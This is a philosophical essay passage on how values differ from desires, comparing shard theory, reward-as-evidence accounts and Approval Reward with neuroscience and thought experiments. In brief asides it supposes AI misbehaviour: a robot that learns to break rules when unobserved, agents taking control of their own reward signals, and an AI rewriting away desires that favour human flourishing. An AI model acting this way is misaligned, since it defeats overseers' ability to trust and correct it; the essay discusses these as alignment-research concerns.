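Holton also suggests that there may be two kinds of intrinsic desire, one that comes from reward-based learning and another that comes from judgements about what would be best. Rats engineered to lack a working dopamine system starve unless someone feeds or stimulates them, but this shows only that desires need dopamine to produce action, not that they all originate in the reward system. If Holton is right, something like the distinction between values and desires exists in the brain. He admits that this is speculative given current neuroscience.

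### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two alignment researchers, proposed in 2022 that human values are "shards", influences that form through past reinforcement (their word for reward) and affect a person's decisions when particular contexts activate them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, gives an example in its summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Someone sees a friend smile, which activates their brain's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these occasions, the person has a friendship shard that influences what they do when friends are around or come to mind.

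David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) traces the process back to infancy. A flailing baby happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The sugar triggers an innate reward circuit, which can't isolate the brain activity responsible and so strengthens nearly everything that was active just before. That includes whatever made the baby reach for a bright red disk, as well as whatever caused its random twitches. Reaching for red disks is strengthened further because it reliably leads to sugar, while the tendency to twitch mostly fails to grow. Over the years, such small routines combine into larger ones that can draw on everything the person knows.

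Shard theory ties values to the contexts that activate them, so it rules out some behavior that "people do what they value" would allow. One commenter on Udell's post mentioned the experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. According to shard theory, his presence activates habits of deference that formed around similar figures. It would be evidence against the theory if ordinary people were equally deferential in the presence of something that didn't resemble those figures at all.

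In a comment on the same post, Steven Byrnes wrote that "desires" or "preferences" would be a better term than "values" for what Udell was describing. One defender of the theory replied that "human values" can mean several things, and that shard theorists generally use it to mean whatever inside a person implements their valuing of things, along with many other preferences, "both wanted and unwanted".

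Another defender went further and described values as the tugs that steer thought and action from moment to moment. By this definition, the commenter might have a narrow "value" against taking COVID tests, because they had once tested positive, realised they would have to isolate alone, and been discouraged from testing by the experience. They admitted that using the word so broadly has a real drawback, so they preferred to call this an anti-COVID-test "subshard". Byrnes answered that he would call it an aversion.

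Byrnes has the stronger argument. Someone with that aversion may also care about the people they could infect, and if both count as values, we need another word for the difference between the concern and the aversion. The first defender already relies on that difference when using the words "wanted and unwanted". The theory also loses nothing by giving up the word "values". Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with Pope, asks whether advanced AI will look like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires", which describes the theory well.

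Most of the theoretical writing on shards dates from 2022 and 2023, judging by the posts collected on LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page. Later work listed there is more experimental. In one 2023 project, researchers studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes but was sometimes drawn to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been during training. These two pulls fit the theory's picture of many motives that depend on context, but the finding doesn't show whether either pull should be called a value.

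Udell himself thought the attempt would probably fail. He had no tidy explanation of how people come to see, long afterwards and with no new reward, that something they did was wrong, and he was unsure whether people can get rid of a value just by reflecting. If they can, a theory on which reinforcement forms values is missing something central to Watson's view.

A later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, reconsidered the theory after AI models had begun writing out their reasoning. One participant thought it described current language models and people's usual behaviour fairly well, but called it a better theory of animals than of adult humans. They expected more intelligence and reflection to make a system more coherent, until it perhaps pursued a single goal or a small set of goals. That is a forecast about AI, and people who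 reflect a great deal still seem to want many things. But the theory does explain more about how motives form than about what happens when someone reflects on them.

### What people admit when they fail their values

If a person's values were the motives they act on, it would be a contradiction to say "I don't always act in accordance with my values." Defenders of the view can avoid this by counting the motives a person doesn't act on as values too, but then the sentence is true of anyone who has ever had to choose. Someone who likes both tea and coffee acts against one of these likings when they choose the other, and it would be very strange to confess to that. The view still has to explain what people are admitting when they say they don't live up to their values.

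Wentworth's commenter reads the statement as describing a conflict resolved in a way the speaker doesn't endorse. This explains the confessional tone, but it brings back the idea of endorsement, unless endorsement is just a matter of some desires opposing others.

Udell's post suggests how that could work. In its example, a law applicant dislikes their own egoistic streak. They turn down the top-ranked school that has accepted them because its environment would feed the streak, even though the salary afterwards would serve many of their other goals. On shard theory, the applicant's other shards together block a choice that would strengthen the egoistic one. Disapproving of the streak would then be this opposition. A commenter objected that any agent that protects its present goals would avoid the school, whether or not it is made of shards. That is a fair criticism of the example as evidence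 for shard theory, but a Humean needs only the general idea that desires can oppose other desires.

When a person's motives conflict, it is hard to say which side he is on. Udell describes someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. When no alcohol is in sight, most of his motives work together to keep him away from it, but when a drink appears, the desire for it takes over. We might say that he endorses sobriety because he plans to avoid drinking and never plans to drink, but this test wouldn't work if he planned for both. Suppose he hides a bottle on Saturday because he expects to pour everything away on Sunday. If he is ashamed of hiding the bottle but not of pouring the alcohol away, few of us would doubt that he endorses sobriety.

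A Humean could count the shame as one more desire on the side of sobriety. But Watson's complaint about Frankfurt applies here too, because an extra desire strengthens that side without making it the drinker's own. The Humean's best answer is that a desire is the drinker's own simply by being stable, having wide support from his other desires, and tending to prevail when he thinks about his life as a whole. "Value" is a name for such desires, with no sharp boundary. This position is reasonable, but it distinguishes values from other desires, though not deeply, so it no longer treats values as whatever moves a person.

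Even a shallow distinction between values and desires can affect which desires last. Byrnes's other main objection to Udell was that an AI with a jumble of desires might modify itself to become more coherent and erase some of them in the process, possibly including any that favour human flourishing. He compared this to how people might erase their unendorsed desires to eat junk food or be cruel, if they could. Another commenter said that, given the chance, they would probably keep a handful of goals, such as having a positive impact and getting very good at some skill, and discard the desires for good food and revenge. Two desires that are equally strong today can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to last, and their strength alone would not reveal this.

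### Wanting to and being drawn to

The word "desire" is also ambiguous, and the Humean argument depends on this ambiguity. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) retells a story from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling badly wants to go for a walk in the country. As he gets up, a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. Gosling visits him with a sinking heart, and says afterwards that he didn't want to go at all. A sceptic could answer that Gosling was free to take his walk, so he must have wanted the visit more.

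Heathwood thinks both are right, because they are using "want" in different senses. In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it, and what a person wants most is what they would choose. In the other sense, to want something is to be genuinely attracted to it, to find it appealing and look forward to it at least a little. Gosling wanted the visit only in the behavioural sense. In an example from Derek Parfit, one friend planning a day with another might say, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do," which makes sense only if "want" is used in both senses.

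If "desire" means attraction, the claim that only desires motivate is false, since Gosling made the visit without any attraction to it. If it means behavioural desire, the claim is nearly true by definition, because anyone who does something voluntarily counts as wanting to do it. Humeans can still maintain that the disposition isn't a belief, and direction of fit gives them some reason to. But they haven't shown that the state behind Gosling's visit has much in common with a craving for fresh air, and anyone who denies a deep line between values and desires needs to show that.

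Heathwood draws the distinction for another purpose, to defend the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. He argues that only attractions count towards this. Suppose a smoker spends a month resisting constant cravings. At every moment he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke, but he is miserable all month. If he then died of something unrelated, the effort would have done him no good. Even a complete record of what moves people would leave out a good deal of what makes their lives go well. Economists tend to prefer the behavioural sense, partly because choices reveal it, but Heathwood replies that a theory of welfare isn't true just because the desires it counts are easy to measure.

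People are attracted to many of the things they value, as in Byrnes's example of peace, so values are not just the wants that move us without appealing to us. Another of Heathwood's cases does seem to fit that description. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you claim to be full because you think letting your friend have it is the selfless thing to do. The slice attracts you, but you give it up because of a value. Heathwood adds, though, that someone whose feelings are in line with their ideals may find the slice less appealing once they think it would be wrong to take it.

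Adding attraction to motivation doesn't separate values from other desires either. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he notices is off, though he sees no point in doing so. Heathwood allows that we could describe every desire by its influence on the will and its degree of attraction, and the urge to turn on radios could match the wish to give up the pizza on both. Yet only the wish to give up the pizza reflects a value, generosity, because the person who has it thinks there is something good about giving up the slice.

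## Values as explained by reward in the brain

A theory of values should explain how someone comes to see some good in giving up a slice of pizza. Two accounts by alignment researchers start from reward, because brains learn a great deal from it. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell proposed in 2024 that the brain treats its rewards as evidence of something called "my values", and learns about those values as it would about any matter of fact. Byrnes, in posts published since 2023, argues that to value something is to desire it and also to like the idea of oneself pursuing it, and that this liking comes mostly from the brain's reward for other people's approval.

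### Learning, wanting and liking

In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, a learner keeps an estimate V(*s*) of how much reward to expect from a situation *s* onwards. When *s* leads to a new situation *s′* and brings a reward *r*, the learner calculates how far the estimate was out:

δ = [*r* + V(*s′*)] − V(*s*)

It then adds this error, or in practice some fraction of it, to V(*s*). Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gives an example in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth a reward of 1. If the mouse expected nothing, the error is 1, and the value of the sound rises from 0 to 1. The next time, the mouse expects the cheese, so the error is zero.

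Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped.

Dopamine does not simply produce pleasure, though. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly different brain systems. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, as human babies do, so experimenters can measure how much a rat likes a taste separately from how hard it will work for it. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats stopped eating, like rats engineered to lack dopamine, but they licked their lips as much as ever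 when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran to a sweet reward faster than other mice but gave no sign of enjoying it more.

An animal can even start to want something before it has ever liked it. In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that the appearance of a certain lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt, which they had never craved before. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although every squirt they had tasted had been disgusting.

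"Reward" can mean a signal that drives learning, a pull towards something, or the pleasure of having it, and neuroscientists still disagree about how much of dopamine's role is in learning and how much is in the pull. None of these is the same as valuing. A smoker may feel drawn to cigarettes that they stopped enjoying years ago, and neither fact settles whether they value smoking. But the research does show that reward is not one quantity, so we can't read a person's values directly from "their rewards".

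### Rewards as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell start from the way people talk about their values. People say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that for years they mistook a social script for their own values. In saying so, they admit that they held false beliefs about their values. Wentworth and Lorell think people learn *about* their values by building a mental model of them and correcting it. A rat that presses a lever more often after getting food has also learned, but it need not have learned about anything.

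If so, something must count as evidence of values. But facts about how the world is don't seem to establish what anyone should pursue, a difficulty that philosophers call the is-ought gap. The role of rewards is also unclear, since they plainly shape what people value without being what people value. Wentworth and Lorell propose that rewards are the evidence, which would solve both puzzles.

Their main example concerns escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. Clara eats some without knowing what they are. They taste good, and from this reward she concludes that escamoles are worth eating. Then somebody tells her what they are. She pictures herself chewing squirming larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Somebody else tells her that escamoles are very healthy. Clara already believes that she values health, so she thinks better of them again, although the news gives her no pleasant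 feeling. Finally, she reflects that she is automatically averse to putting insects in her mouth, so she would probably have felt disgusted whether or not escamoles went against her values. She decides that her disgust is weaker evidence about her values than it seemed, and she partly overrides it.

Statisticians call the final step explaining away. Wet pavement may be due to rain or a sprinkler. If we learn that the sprinkler was running, we should think rain less likely than when we knew only that the pavement was wet, because the sprinkler already explains the wet pavement.

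Some invented numbers show how this works for Clara, leaving aside the news about health. Let N be the proposition that eating escamoles goes against her values, H the proposition that she has a built-in aversion to insects, and D the proposition that she feels disgust. After the first pleasant taste, she gives N a probability of 0.2. She has never thought much about H, but would give it 0.3, and she treats N and H as independent. The table gives the probability that she feels disgust in each case.

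| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **N is true** | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| **N is false** | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Averaging over H gives the probability of disgust if escamoles go against her values, and if they don't:

P(D | N) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.845

P(D | not N) = 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

When she feels the disgust, Bayes' rule tells her how likely N now is:

P(N | D) = (0.2 × 0.845) / (0.2 × 0.845 + 0.8 × 0.275) ≈ 0.43

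Then she reflects, and becomes sure that she has the aversion. Only the first column of the table still applies:

P(N | D, H) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23

The disgust more than doubled Clara's suspicion that escamoles are not for her. Recognising the aversion removed most of that increase, but not all of it, because disgust is still slightly more likely if N is true. She received no new reward between the second result and the third, so she changed her mind about what she values just by understanding where a feeling came from, which is the most distinctive thing this account allows.

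The calculation assumes, however, that the aversion to insects isn't one of Clara's values. If it is, discovering the aversion should raise the probability of N to 1 instead of lowering it to 0.23. One commenter asked Wentworth and Lorell how he was to know that his hardcoded reactions aren't values. Bayes' rule doesn't resolve this, because somebody has to decide what N covers before using it.

### The squirgle on the screen

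Byrnes pointed out that the word "learning" suggests there is something to learn about, and said he doubted that people's desires converge on anything that deserves to be called their values. Wentworth replied that he was claiming only that brains model the world *as though* there were such a thing. He compared this to a reasoning program that is built to believe it lives in a simple computer game but is really connected to his webcam. The program would keep trying to learn the positions of objects in the game even though no such objects existed.

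Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, gives a more hopeful comparison. Its example is a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. Computer code generates the pictures, so no squirgle exists anywhere, but a viewer can still recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there after it turns round, and discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that the pictures are easier to describe as many views of one object than as a long series of coloured dots. The follow-up claims that values are real in the same way, with rewards in place of the pictures. On this view, a person has values to the extent that we can describe their rewards more briefly by supposing that a consistent set of values generates them.

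Wentworth and Lorell say that this is an empirical claim. If a person's rewards don't compress in this way, a sceptic is right to say that there is nothing there to learn about. Nobody can yet record all of a person's reward signals, so for now the best evidence is that people find it useful to think of themselves as having values, which is suggestive but much weaker than a measurement would be.

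The comparison does help with another commenter's objection. He argued that if Clara tries escamoles and they disappoint her, she has learned something about escamoles and nothing about her values. If she outgrows a teenage ideal, he said, her values have changed, as wine changes in a barrel, and we needn't suppose that a deeper value was there all along. He is surely right about many cases. People say "I used to care deeply about that" as readily as "I thought I cared about that", and those who say the first aren't admitting to a mistake.

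But the television analogy can account for both remarks. If the screen shows one squirgle for an hour and a different one afterwards, the squirgle has changed. If the viewer notices a feathery patch that was visible in all the earlier pictures, only their beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell say that ageing and pregnancy change a person's values, since they alter the rewards that the person's body produces. Their example of a change only in beliefs is someone who believes he values power, but feels squeamish when he gets a chance to step on other people to acquire it. If he would have been just as squeamish at any earlier time, he was wrong about how much he valued power.

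De Font-Reaulx defends an academic version of the same idea, which he calls evidentialism. He compares reward to vision. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, and the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. He argues that the brain similarly uses reward signals to update an estimate of what he calls basic value, which is what a person is trying to get. This explains why most people see something wrong with a life spent pressing a button that stimulates the brain's reward system. Pressing it would be like creating an optical illusion and then believing it. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had earlier proposed a similar design for artificial agents, to stop the agents from taking control of their own reward signals.

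De Font-Reaulx denies that he is committed to values that really exist in the world. Someone called Kurt could organise his whole life around holiness, and we could explain everything he does by saying that he seeks it, even if nothing is holy. But unlike Wentworth and Lorell, de Font-Reaulx holds that basic value never changes, only people's estimates of it. On his view, a woman who cares about different things after having a child has received new evidence. His mathematics also shows how the learning can fail. If the true target is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, the learner never finds the target, however much it eats. The theorist stipulates the target in the mathematics, but for an actual person with a sweet tooth, we would need some reason to say that the target is health and the signal is misleading, rather than that the target is sugar.

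### Errors with nothing behind them

The main objection to treating rewards as evidence of values is that there may be nothing apart from the rewards to check them against. If half of a television screen turns blue while it is showing a real apple, we can look at the apple and see that it is still whole. If there never was an apple, "the television has gone wrong" and "the picture now includes a blue square" describe the screen equally well. The commenter who pressed this objection gave the example of someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless during an illness. We could say that the illness is interfering with the person's rewards, or that what they value is singing while healthy. He thought that both descriptions fit everything that could ever be observed, so two people who disagreed about them could not settle it.

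He also thought that such disagreements really occur. Some people are horrified at the idea of spending their lives in an experience machine, which would make everything seem wonderful but be an illusion. Others would happily get in, as long as they forgot doing so. They think the pleasures of the machine are what matters, while the people who are horrified think those pleasures are false readings.

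Wentworth answered that it is normal for some uncertainty to remain after all the evidence is in. In the simplest model of a gas, the velocities of the particles follow a normal distribution whose variance is proportional to the temperature. Someone who knew every particle's velocity would still be very slightly unsure of the temperature, even though the model contains only particles, and temperature is still a useful idea. He said that if two people with similar rewards still disagree about the experience machine, they must have had different prior assumptions, which their brains would physically embody in some way.

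The comparison with temperature is less reassuring than it looks, because more data doesn't always reduce uncertainty about values. With *n* particles moving in three dimensions, the remaining uncertainty is roughly √(2/(3*n*)) of the temperature. That is about one part in a hundred billion for the air in a large glass, and adding more air makes it smaller. But a lifetime of further rewards would not help decide between "illness interferes with her love of singing" and "she values singing while healthy", because each new reward fits both explanations.

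A better answer, which follows from the television analogy, is to prefer the shorter description. Illness usually dulls the pleasure of food, jokes and company as well as singing. It is simpler to say that the illness dulls everything than to add "while healthy" to each thing the person values. That simplicity is a principled reason to call the missing pleasure an error in this case.

The same rule seems to give the wrong result for escamoles. Clara's disgust at eating insects is steady, specific and probably lifelong, and "she disvalues eating insects" is at least as short as "she has an aversion to eating insects that isn't one of her values". Wentworth and Lorell could reply that we know from experience how reward systems go wrong, just as we know that televisions tend to fail by turning a solid colour. But we learned how televisions fail by comparing them with things we could see for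 ourselves, and nobody has been able to do that with rewards. Clara may have an excellent reason to disown her disgust, for instance that it would stop her from enjoying good food with her friends, but that reason is based on other things she cares about and doesn't depend on the disgust being a false reading.

A thought experiment in the comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* raises a further difficulty. Suppose that your brain loses all its reward signals, so that nothing excites or disgusts you, and somebody gives you a device for programming them back in. You would probably try to restore your old excitement at solving problems and warmth towards your friends. This suggests that your values determine your rewards, rather than the other way round. Wentworth compared this to a company that loses its main database and rebuilds it from temporary copies. The main database was still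 the authoritative record, and the copies were useful only because they came from it.

That explains how you would know what to restore, but the account is harder to accept if the rewards do not return. Someone who has been severely depressed for two years may get no pleasure from her children and feel no pull towards them, yet still look after them and say that nothing matters more to her. On the television analogy, the screen has been blank for two years and she has only a memory of the programme, but most of us would say that she values her children now.

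### Liking the idea of oneself

Byrnes explains the same facts by whether thoughts seem good or bad to people, without supposing that people are trying to discover anything. On his view, the thought of a thing can seem good while the thought of oneself pursuing it seems bad, or the reverse. Someone may like the thought of candy but dislike the thought of being someone who is eating candy again, or dislike the thought of homework but like the thought of being someone who enjoys it. When both the thing and the idea of themselves pursuing it appeal, people tend to say they value it. When only the thing appeals, they describe an urge, often as if it came from outside them.

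This difference also affects what people do. Someone who likes the idea of pursuing X will plan how to get more of it, work for it, and protect the desire if they can. Byrnes says he wants his nose scratched when it itches, but he would be just as happy if an AI stopped the itch. If he really wanted children and had none, he would not accept having the desire removed as a solution.

Wentworth thinks his account already covers this. If the brain expects anything of real value to be rewarding both in itself and as something to imagine doing, a mismatch between the two is a sign that something is wrong. The reward may be misleading, or the person's social circle may be teaching them to want things that aren't good for them. Wentworth and Byrnes agree about the pattern, but Wentworth treats it as a clue to what a person values, while Byrnes thinks it is most of what there is to explain.

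### From approval to pride

Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why the idea of oneself pursuing something has an appeal of its own, and argues for this explanation in several steps.

The drive to be liked starts with two people paying attention to each other. If Zoe is looking at me and seems pleased, my brain gives me a reward, and if she seems displeased, it gives me the opposite. The effect is strongest if I like or admire her. Byrnes thinks this drive is closely related to compassion. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, compassion amounts to wanting Ahmed to feel pleasure, while the drive to be liked amounts to wanting him to feel pleasure when he thinks about me. Ahmed is often thinking about me when he has just caught my eye, so a single mechanism could produce both.

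The reward then spreads from real approval to imagined approval. Picturing Zoe's reaction gives me a weaker version of the same reward, even when she isn't in the room. I can do this at any moment without effort, and Byrnes suspects that most people do it perhaps 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He calls the feeling pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little of it when he puts on a pair, even if nobody is going to see him.

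Next, Byrnes argues that thinking about oneself is tied to thinking about how one looks to others. I can think about a pain in my knee without thinking of anyone else, but thinking of myself as a person with a bad knee is close to seeing myself from outside. So when I think about myself, I tend to imagine what other people would think, and the thought seems good or bad largely depending on whether they would approve. If the idea of myself pursuing X seems good for this reason, I will experience the desire for X as my own (ego-syntonic) and want to keep it.

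Suppose a person likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If all their friends admire people who love the outdoors, they will probably see walking as an expression of who they are, and complain that they skipped today's walk because they are addicted to some silly book. If their friends instead admire the well-read, the same person will complain that restlessness kept them from reading, even though they may like each activity exactly as much in both cases.

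Approval can also make a distant goal attractive now. Byrnes thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car is more likely to enjoy saving from the start than to put up with something unpleasant for the reward at the end. The enjoyment would come from being proud of the plan and telling friends how it is going, or at least imagining telling them.

Not every reward for good behaviour would lead to this. Suppose an engineer presses a hidden reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be *seen* following the rules, and so to break them when she isn't looking. Approval Reward differs because it responds to a person's thoughts, so someone who hides a theft from everyone they know can still feel ashamed of it.

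People endorse some things that nobody around them admires, and Byrnes doesn't claim that approval is the only source of endorsement. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends or favourite celebrities might admire people who know about wine. Or Bob might just love drinking it, which would draw him to other people who love wine. He would start to admire them, and then be proud of being the sort of person they would approve of. Byrnes says he is still hazy about some details of this second route.

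This makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute. If someone is proud of something nobody approves of, we can say that they have in mind a dead grandparent, a character in a film, or readers who don't exist yet. Byrnes says that people who think they are rebelling to be their true selves have almost certainly got their norms from someone else. He may be right, but unless we can identify the admired person independently, we will be able to find one for any value.

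### How much of this is neuroscience

There is good evidence that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward and, at least in rodents, that wanting a reward and liking it can occur separately. Researchers have also identified groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, that are active in hungry animals and help drive them to eat. Byrnes uses these neurons as a model for how a social drive might work.

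The social drive itself is conjecture. *Social drives 1* attributes both compassion and the wish for approval to a "compassion / spite circuit" that nobody has found, and Byrnes still called it putative in 2026. He expects it to consist of a few small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A 2026 preprint of his sketch explains why it is hard to see how such a circuit could work. On Byrnes's view, the parts of the brain that learn start out roughly random, while the genes specify the parts that issue rewards. The genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity in a learned model of the world will come to mean "Zoe is pleased with me", yet the reward has to respond to that pattern.

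Byrnes supports the steps from approval to self-image mainly by introspection and by how much they would explain. For example, he noticed that when somebody he respects praises one of his posts, he has a strong urge to reread it, and he now thinks that he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph as he reads. Other theories could explain some of the same things. Some evolutionary psychologists think people have a specific instinct for deceiving themselves about their motives, and others explain a flattering self-image as ordinary wishful thinking. Byrnes rejects both theories, but no experiment has yet compared them with his proposal.

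One commenter's testimony does bear on cause and effect. Responding to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, which applies Byrnes's theory to AI, they reported deliberately changing whose approval they imagined, from a vague ideal judge to a fictional type of person they chose. They had been selfless to an unhealthy degree, and now felt proud of doing things for their own benefit, which had almost never happened before. But the deaths of people they loved also hardly affected them any more, and they called the result a mess. Byrnes's theory would lead us to expect the pride, at least. However, this is one person's account of their own mind, and someone who sets out to become more selfish may succeed for other reasons.

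Wentworth and Lorell's account is no better established. Research on dopamine shows that brains learn from reward, but not that they use it as evidence about a hidden quantity. In the equation for δ, V is only an estimate of future reward. The monkey recordings are equally consistent with a brain that only predicts and pursues rewards.

### A mind with no Approval Reward

Byrnes expects that most artificial agents trained by reward would have nothing like the human division between values and urges. Language models may be an exception, because they learn so much by imitating people. He reasons that the main effect of wanting something is getting it. If an agent wants to cure cancer, that desire makes a cure more likely, so the agent will also approve of that desire. Such an agent would want to have whatever desires it has, so its second-order desires, in Frankfurt's terms, would match its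 first-order ones.

Such an agent could still have two competing desires, X and Y. Byrnes thinks the agent is more likely to settle on a compromise than to have one desire eliminate the other, even though it could get more of X if it stopped caring about Y, and vice versa. Suppose its overall satisfaction is log *x* + log *y*, where *x* and *y* are the hours it spends on each. Each extra hour on X then adds less than the one before, and the agent does best by dividing its time equally. It has no reason to change this arrangement or to regard either desire as foreign to it.

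The example works because both desires keep the same strength all day, which human desires often don't. When there is no alcohol in sight, Udell's binge drinker would gladly delete his desire for it, since it will wreck plans that matter more to him. He doesn't need anyone's approval to see this. Berridge's experiments help explain such desires by showing that a cue can make an animal strongly want something it enjoys no more than before. An artificial agent whose desires flared up in this way might come to treat some of them much as people treat unwanted urges.

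So a system without Approval Reward could probably disown a desire as a nuisance, but whether it could be ashamed of one is less clear. The drinker thinks he will regret the evening, but he may also think drinking makes him a pathetic person, and the second thought is the one Byrnes's theory explains.

### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when people learn where their feelings come from. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, Clara should become more willing to eat escamoles when she learns that her disgust is a built-in reaction, even if she is alone and nobody she admires has an opinion about insects. Byrnes's theory gives no reason to expect this. It predicts that she will begin to disown her disgust if she makes friends who admire adventurous eaters, even if she learns nothing new about its cause.

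Wentworth and Lorell can accept that the friends would have some effect, since the friends' approval is rewarding and so would count as evidence. But if Clara then realises that she is proud of eating insects only because her friends are impressed, the reasoning that explained away her disgust should also explain away her pride. She should conclude that she never valued escamoles so much. On Byrnes's theory, her pride should survive the discovery as long as she goes on imagining the same friends. People do sometimes say that they were only following a social script, which favours Wentworth and Lorell. But many people admire those who think for themselves, so giving up a script can also win approval. Studying people whose friends don't care about authenticity would be more informative.

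An example from Byrnes suggests that knowing the cause of a feeling isn't always enough to make someone discount it. Someone takes an allergy pill that makes them drowsy. At first they treat the drowsiness as an effect of the pill and struggle on with their work. Later they think, to hell with work and New Year's resolutions, I'm tired and I'm going to sleep. They knew about the pill the whole time, but at some point they began to treat sleeping as what they themselves wanted. Wentworth could reply that drowsy people reason badly, which is true, but this reply is less convincing because wide-awake people sometimes do the same thing.

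People who care unusually little about approval provide another test. Byrnes suggests that sociopaths have very weak Approval Reward, so they should seldom feel that a desire is alien to them, and should have a less fixed idea of who they are. Wentworth and Lorell's account predicts no such difference. A sociopath still has to work out which of many sources of reward to trust, so should be as able as anyone else to decide that a craving is misleading. When asked in 2025 how he would describe sociopaths' reflective desires, Byrnes said he didn't know. In May 2026 he added that what some of them say about lacking a stable sense of self now made good sense to him. This supports his theory only weakly, because he fitted the explanation to existing reports. We would learn more by asking sociopaths who are trying to quit smoking whether the craving feels like part of them.

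## Cases on which the views disagree

If asked, most of those smokers would presumably agree at once to have the craving deleted, but few people would let anyone delete their love for their children. The removal test relies on this difference, and the four accounts explain it differently. They also differ on the cases of a man who is ashamed of being gay and a person who runs an errand without enjoying it.

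### Satisfying a wish or deleting it

Byrnes would let an AI stop his nose from itching instead of scratching it, but he wouldn't let it delete his wish for children. Without the wish, he would no longer be unhappy about not having children, but he still wouldn't have any. So he counts the wish for children as a value and the wish to have his nose scratched as a mere desire. Wentworth counts even having an itchy nose scratched as a value, though perhaps not an important one.

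The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had used a similar test years earlier. He imagined being on a diet with a cookie in front of him. If there were instead only a red button that would send a cookie from the shop to his stomach, he would have no urge to press it. He would happily press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him, he wouldn't be upset later about missing it. A boy who wants to be an astronaut, by contrast, would press a button that made him one, refuse to press a button that removed the ambition, and be angry if a distraction made him miss the application deadline.

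A reader objected that people can pursue unwanted desires just as resourcefully as ambitions. Someone who wants heroin, for example, will invent new ways of getting it. The reply was that people would still treat the two differently if they could delete them. Someone who wants peace on earth would refuse to press a button that removed the desire, while someone who "wanted" heroin would press it and consider the problem solved.

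The same discussion produced a counterexample. Someone who hated their procrastination admitted that they avoided trying the remedies they read about, for fear that the remedies might work. Their desire to dawdle is about as hard to remove as the boy's ambition, but they don't value dawdling.

One could answer that people often resist the treatment rather than the result. Another commenter used this to explain why addicts find it hard to check into rehab, which is long and unpleasant, probably lowers their status, and benefits them only much later. A button would have none of these drawbacks. But this answer fits the procrastinator less well, because they fear that the remedy will work. The result of the test can also depend on when someone takes it. One commenter found their taste for browsing a website unwelcome before a job interview but acceptable afterwards, when they needed to unwind.

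The nose example is weaker than the cookie example. Someone with an itch mainly wants the discomfort to end, so an AI that stops the itch satisfies that desire. Removing the wish for children would instead delete a desire without satisfying it. In the cookie example, the desire also goes unsatisfied, because the green button leaves the cookie uneaten.

An AI could also supply the feeling of getting something without the thing itself. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* recounts a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills that simulate the joy of scientific discovery to replace the real thing. The writer agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. *Goal-thinking vs desire-thinking* suggests an explanation, which is that someone who thinks in terms of goals fears being thwarted or losing the ability to achieve them. The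 pill and the deletion button both threaten that ability, but someone who only wants to stop feeling an unmet need has no such reason to refuse them.

Someone who could have any desire deleted might give up the urge to scratch an itch but refuse to give up the wish for children. If values are desires that people endorse, this refusal is evidence that the wish is a value, because people usually want to keep the desires they endorse. If values are whatever moves people to act, both desires are values, and the refusal shows only that another motive protects the wish. People who want children have such a motive, because they are less likely to have any if they stop wanting them.

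Byrnes's theory makes the more specific prediction that someone who longs for children, but whose friends all find parenthood embarrassing, should be unusually willing to remove the longing. This follows from his claim in *Social drives 2* that whether people treat a desire as their own strongly predicts what they would change about themselves with drugs or therapy, if they could.

On Wentworth's view, deleting the wish would change a person's values without satisfying them. He says in the comments on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that he would think about future ways of overwriting values much as most people think about heroin. People's current values typically make them want to avoid such a change, but once it has happened they have no particular reason to undo it, at least from their own point of view. So a person should refuse to have the wish for children deleted, but should be content without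 it if someone deletes it anyway. This view is consistent, but it means the test works only if we ask the person before the wish is deleted.

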